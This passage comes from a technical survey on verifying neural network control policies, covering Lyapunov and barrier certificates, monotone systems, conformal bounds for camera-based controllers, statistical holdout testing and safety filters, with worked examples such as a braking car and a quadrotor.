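Suppose the system starts in B with V below ρ. After one step it is still in B and V is lower, so the same argument applies to every later step. With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. The proof covers unlimited time, and no error accumulates because the verifier only checks one step.

A barrier function h provides safety without requiring the system to settle. In continuous time, it is enough that h never falls faster than αh, for some positive α, wherever h ≥ 0. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does, so the system cannot cross the boundary h = 0.

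α,β-CROWN can check such conditions directly, because the policy, the physics and V together form one long formula. It splits the box of states and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. The target itself causes trouble, since V and its decrease both vanish there and even a slightly loose bound fails. The tutorial's sample code therefore allows the condition to fail by up to one millionth. With κ = 0.1 this is harmless, because V still falls to about one hundred-thousandth. In continuous time, the usual solution is to exclude a small region around the target and prove that the system enters it and stays.

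Finding V is the hard part. A policy trained only to perform well does not come with a V, so developers often train the two together. They search for states that break the condition, add them to the training data and retrain. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, avoid a separate verification step by building the training loss from over-approximated sets, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to verify.

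These proofs have become much faster, but the systems remain small. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver, and certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) still used dReal for a system with three state variables, an iron ball held up by a magnet.

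*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a GPU-based verifier that is much faster than earlier ones that ran on CPUs or used simpler bounds, and tests its controllers on six simulated systems. According to the paper, the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Ladner and colleagues report that each instance of the quadrotor benchmark in the network verification competition covers only a ring of states between two levels of V.

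### A system with 13,659 states

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (November 2026) certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, laid out like a power grid, in 13 minutes. They used 13,666 simulator queries and no formula for the dynamics.

The method works for monotone systems, in which a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state later:

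x ≤ y and u ≤ v ⇒ f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where the inequalities apply to every component. In their traffic model, for example, extra cars on a road never leave any stretch of it emptier afterwards. The unsafe set must have a matching shape, so that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. A limit on traffic density has this shape, but an obstacle in the middle of a room does not.

Alavi and colleagues train a barrier function B that can only rise as the state increases, and divide the state space into boxes. Within a box, the highest corner leads to the highest next value of B, so a simulation from that corner covers the whole box. On a population model with three species, their method took six seconds, while two earlier methods, which do not use monotonicity, failed to converge within 12 hours.

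In a monotone system with this kind of unsafe set, a lower input is always at least as safe as a higher one. No policy can therefore be safer than one that always applies the lowest input, so the neural network may not be needed. If the inputs are disturbances, a simulation from the highest starting state with the highest disturbance bounds every possible run. If that simulation stays safe and returns to a state no higher than its start, every run is safe forever.

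The learned policy must also be monotone, which rules out ordinary feedback such as braking harder at higher speed. Alavi and colleagues respond to such worries by pointing out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, a fact immrax relies on. But the embedding only over-approximates the original system, so the usual overshoot returns and the success with 13,659 states does not extend to quadrotors.

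### Policies that use a camera

A policy that works from images adds a different problem, because nobody has an exact formula for the picture that a camera will take in a given state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid modelling the camera. They treat it and the network that reads its images as one noisy sensor,

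y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the quantity that the controller needs, such as a car's position, and v is the error. They bound v from data and then run ordinary closed-loop reachability with the worst error inside the bound.

The size of the error depends on where the car is, so the method divides the state space into regions. A calibration run's score for a region is the largest error made while the car was there, and split conformal prediction turns these scores into an error bound for that region. The bound for region i fails during a new run with probability at most αᵢ. These probabilities add up to 5%, so the chance that any bound fails during the run is at most 5%, even though errors within a run may be closely related.

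Geng and colleagues' first example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It has two state variables, each run lasts 90 steps, and the 240,000-pixel images are deliberately blurred. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to set the bounds. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that sets a bound for each time step, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time.

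Geng and colleagues report splitting the starting positions into 200 intervals of width 0.0001. Those intervals would cover only a fifth of the stated range, so the width is probably a misprint.

The second example is a model racing car with four state variables and a laser scanner, analyzed over 50 steps. A simple steering rule controls the car in place of a neural policy. The bounds come from 1,000 runs, again for a 5% error rate. The car provably stays at least 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm under the earlier method. The total area of the reachable sets is only 0.5% smaller than the earlier method's, so there is almost none of the advantage seen in Mountain Car.

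The 5% is an average over calibration sets, with no separate δ. It is much too high for most safety purposes, but with seven regions and equal shares, lowering it to one in a million would take about seven million calibration runs.

### Sets in a learned space

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, tackle a quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The system has 16 state variables, which a network called an encoder compresses to eight numbers, z. In this smaller space, three linear functions h(z) = w·z + b measure safety. The state estimate is never exact, so the method passes a zonotope of possible states through the encoder and uses the lowest value of h anywhere in the result. If that zonotope has centre c and line segments Gⱼ, the lowest value is

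w·c + b − Σⱼ |w·Gⱼ|.

In simulation, the quadrotor passed through the gate in all five test scenarios. It passed in one when the controller evaluated h at the estimated state alone, and in two when the controller also subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031, the average of the sum in the formula over all three functions. For vertical clearance, the sum averaged 0.070 and never exceeded 0.094, so the fixed margin was bound to be too small there. A separate margin for each function, set at its largest observed value, would have been a fairer comparison.

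The method does not yet provide a safety certificate for the physical system. A proof would require the learned dynamics in the compressed space to be accurate, but the largest error over 547 validation steps was 2.46, which exceeds the allowance for errors in all three functions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they set the allowance at the 99.5th percentile of observed errors, not at a worst case. Five successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even in randomly drawn scenarios, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%.

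### Testing complete runs

Testing complete runs requires neither bounds on the network nor a formula for the camera. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies such tests to Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the two-player game that Fisac and colleagues solved for their drone. For larger systems, a neural network can approximate the solution, but its errors may make the claimed safe set too large. The analyst therefore draws random states from that set, runs the resulting policy from each, and bounds the share that fail. As in any holdout test, 1,375 runs without a failure are enough for ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶. The bound covers the average failure rate over the claimed set, so a small part of the set may still be entirely unsafe.

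In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) combine worst-case sets with a statistical test. They compute a zonotope for each time step, working backwards from the target. From any state in one zonotope, some allowed action leads into the next under every disturbance within the bounds. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope. Because the sets guarantee only that a safe action exists, not that the network will choose it, the final certificate comes from conformal prediction and is only statistical. Their example is the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a position and a heading.

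Testing complete runs is the only one of these methods that applies unchanged to a robot policy with billions of parameters that folds laundry from camera images. At two minutes each, 1,375 trials would take a robot 46 hours. A team that runs 50 trials and sees five failures can state with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 20%. If a second policy fails ten times in 50, it may be no worse than the first, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

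The trials must also resemble the robot's future work. Fifty attempts on one laboratory table provide little evidence of how the robot will perform in other people's kitchens. The team also has to test again after any retraining.

### What "scalable" refers to

"Scalable" means different things in different papers on these methods. It may mean that a method can handle a large network, many state variables or a long run, or that it can rule out very rare failures. No method in the table does all four for a general system.

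| Method and example | State variables | Steps covered | Samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, quadrotor | 12 | 50 | None | No run from the starting set fails |
| Lyapunov function, levitated iron ball | 3 | Unlimited | Recorded data | Every run from the certified region approaches the target |
| Monotone barrier function, oscillators | 13,659 | Unlimited | 13,666 queries | No run fails, if the system is monotone |
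| Regional conformal bounds, Mountain Car | 2 | 90 | 1,500 runs | At most 5% of random runs leave the computed sets |
| Sets in a learned space, quadrotor with load | 16 | One gate passage | 5 test scenarios | None yet |
| Holdout test, any fixed policy | Any | Length of the test | 1,375 clean runs | At most 1% of random runs fail, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ |

CORA proved in 33 seconds that the policy for ARCH-COMP's 12-state quadrotor works from every state in the starting set. An engineer could instead simulate 1,375 flights from random starting states. Suppose the policy fails only in a corner that takes up a tenth of the range in each of the six starting variables. That corner holds one millionth of the set, so there is a 0.14% chance that any of the flights starts there. A sound verifier could not certify the policy for the whole set if it failed in that corner.

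If the policy had a billion parameters, the comparison would favor testing instead. The test would still take 1,375 flights, while CORA would have to bound the outputs of a network that size at each of 50 steps. The test could also use a real quadrotor, which would include the effects of gusts and worn motors that the equations omit. A longer flight would make each test run slower without requiring more runs, but reachability error would accumulate over more steps. A Lyapunov function would remove the time limit, if one could be found and verified for 12 state variables.

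### Safety filters

An engineer can also leave the policy uncertified and certify a small component, called a safety filter, that overrides the policy when necessary. Fisac and colleagues used one on a drone whose policy was still learning to fly.

For the braking car, a filter needs only one formula. Suppose the policy acts every T = 0.1 seconds and can accelerate by at most a = 2 m/s², and the brakes provide at least b = 7.0 m/s², the lower end of the feasible set. If the policy accelerates as hard as it can for one period and the filter then brakes, a car at speed v needs a distance of

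D(v) = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s this is 31.2 m. The filter lets the policy act while the obstacle is farther away than D(v), and brakes otherwise. A car that starts with enough room to stop then always has enough room, regardless of the policy's size. The filter does not guarantee that the car makes progress, because a bad policy could repeatedly trigger the brakes.

The car's filter has a simple formula, but filters for more complicated systems often come from Hamilton–Jacobi analysis on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

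Some engineers apply the same rule before deployment. They first prove that a set of permitted actions for each state, called a control envelope, keeps the system safe. They then use a network verifier to show that the policy never leaves the envelope. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that this turns a closed-loop problem into one about the network alone. The resulting guarantee has no time limit. For the car, the verifier would have to show that the network brakes at every speed v and every distance up to D(v), which involves only two inputs. The network must be small enough to verify, but the car doesn't need a separate system to override it on the road.

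A filter depends on the same measurements as any other certificate. With the sensor that reads 0.5 too high, the car actually needs up to 32.7 m to stop, so the filter can brake too late even though it works as designed. Similarly, if a camera network places the obstacle 2 m too far away, the filter starts to brake 2 m too late.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses errors of this second kind, including those an attacker causes by altering the camera's input. It combines a Hamilton–Jacobi filter with a verifier that bounds the perception network's output over a box of possible inputs. A car could use these bounds by braking whenever they include a distance that is too short, though looser bounds would make it brake unnecessarily more often.
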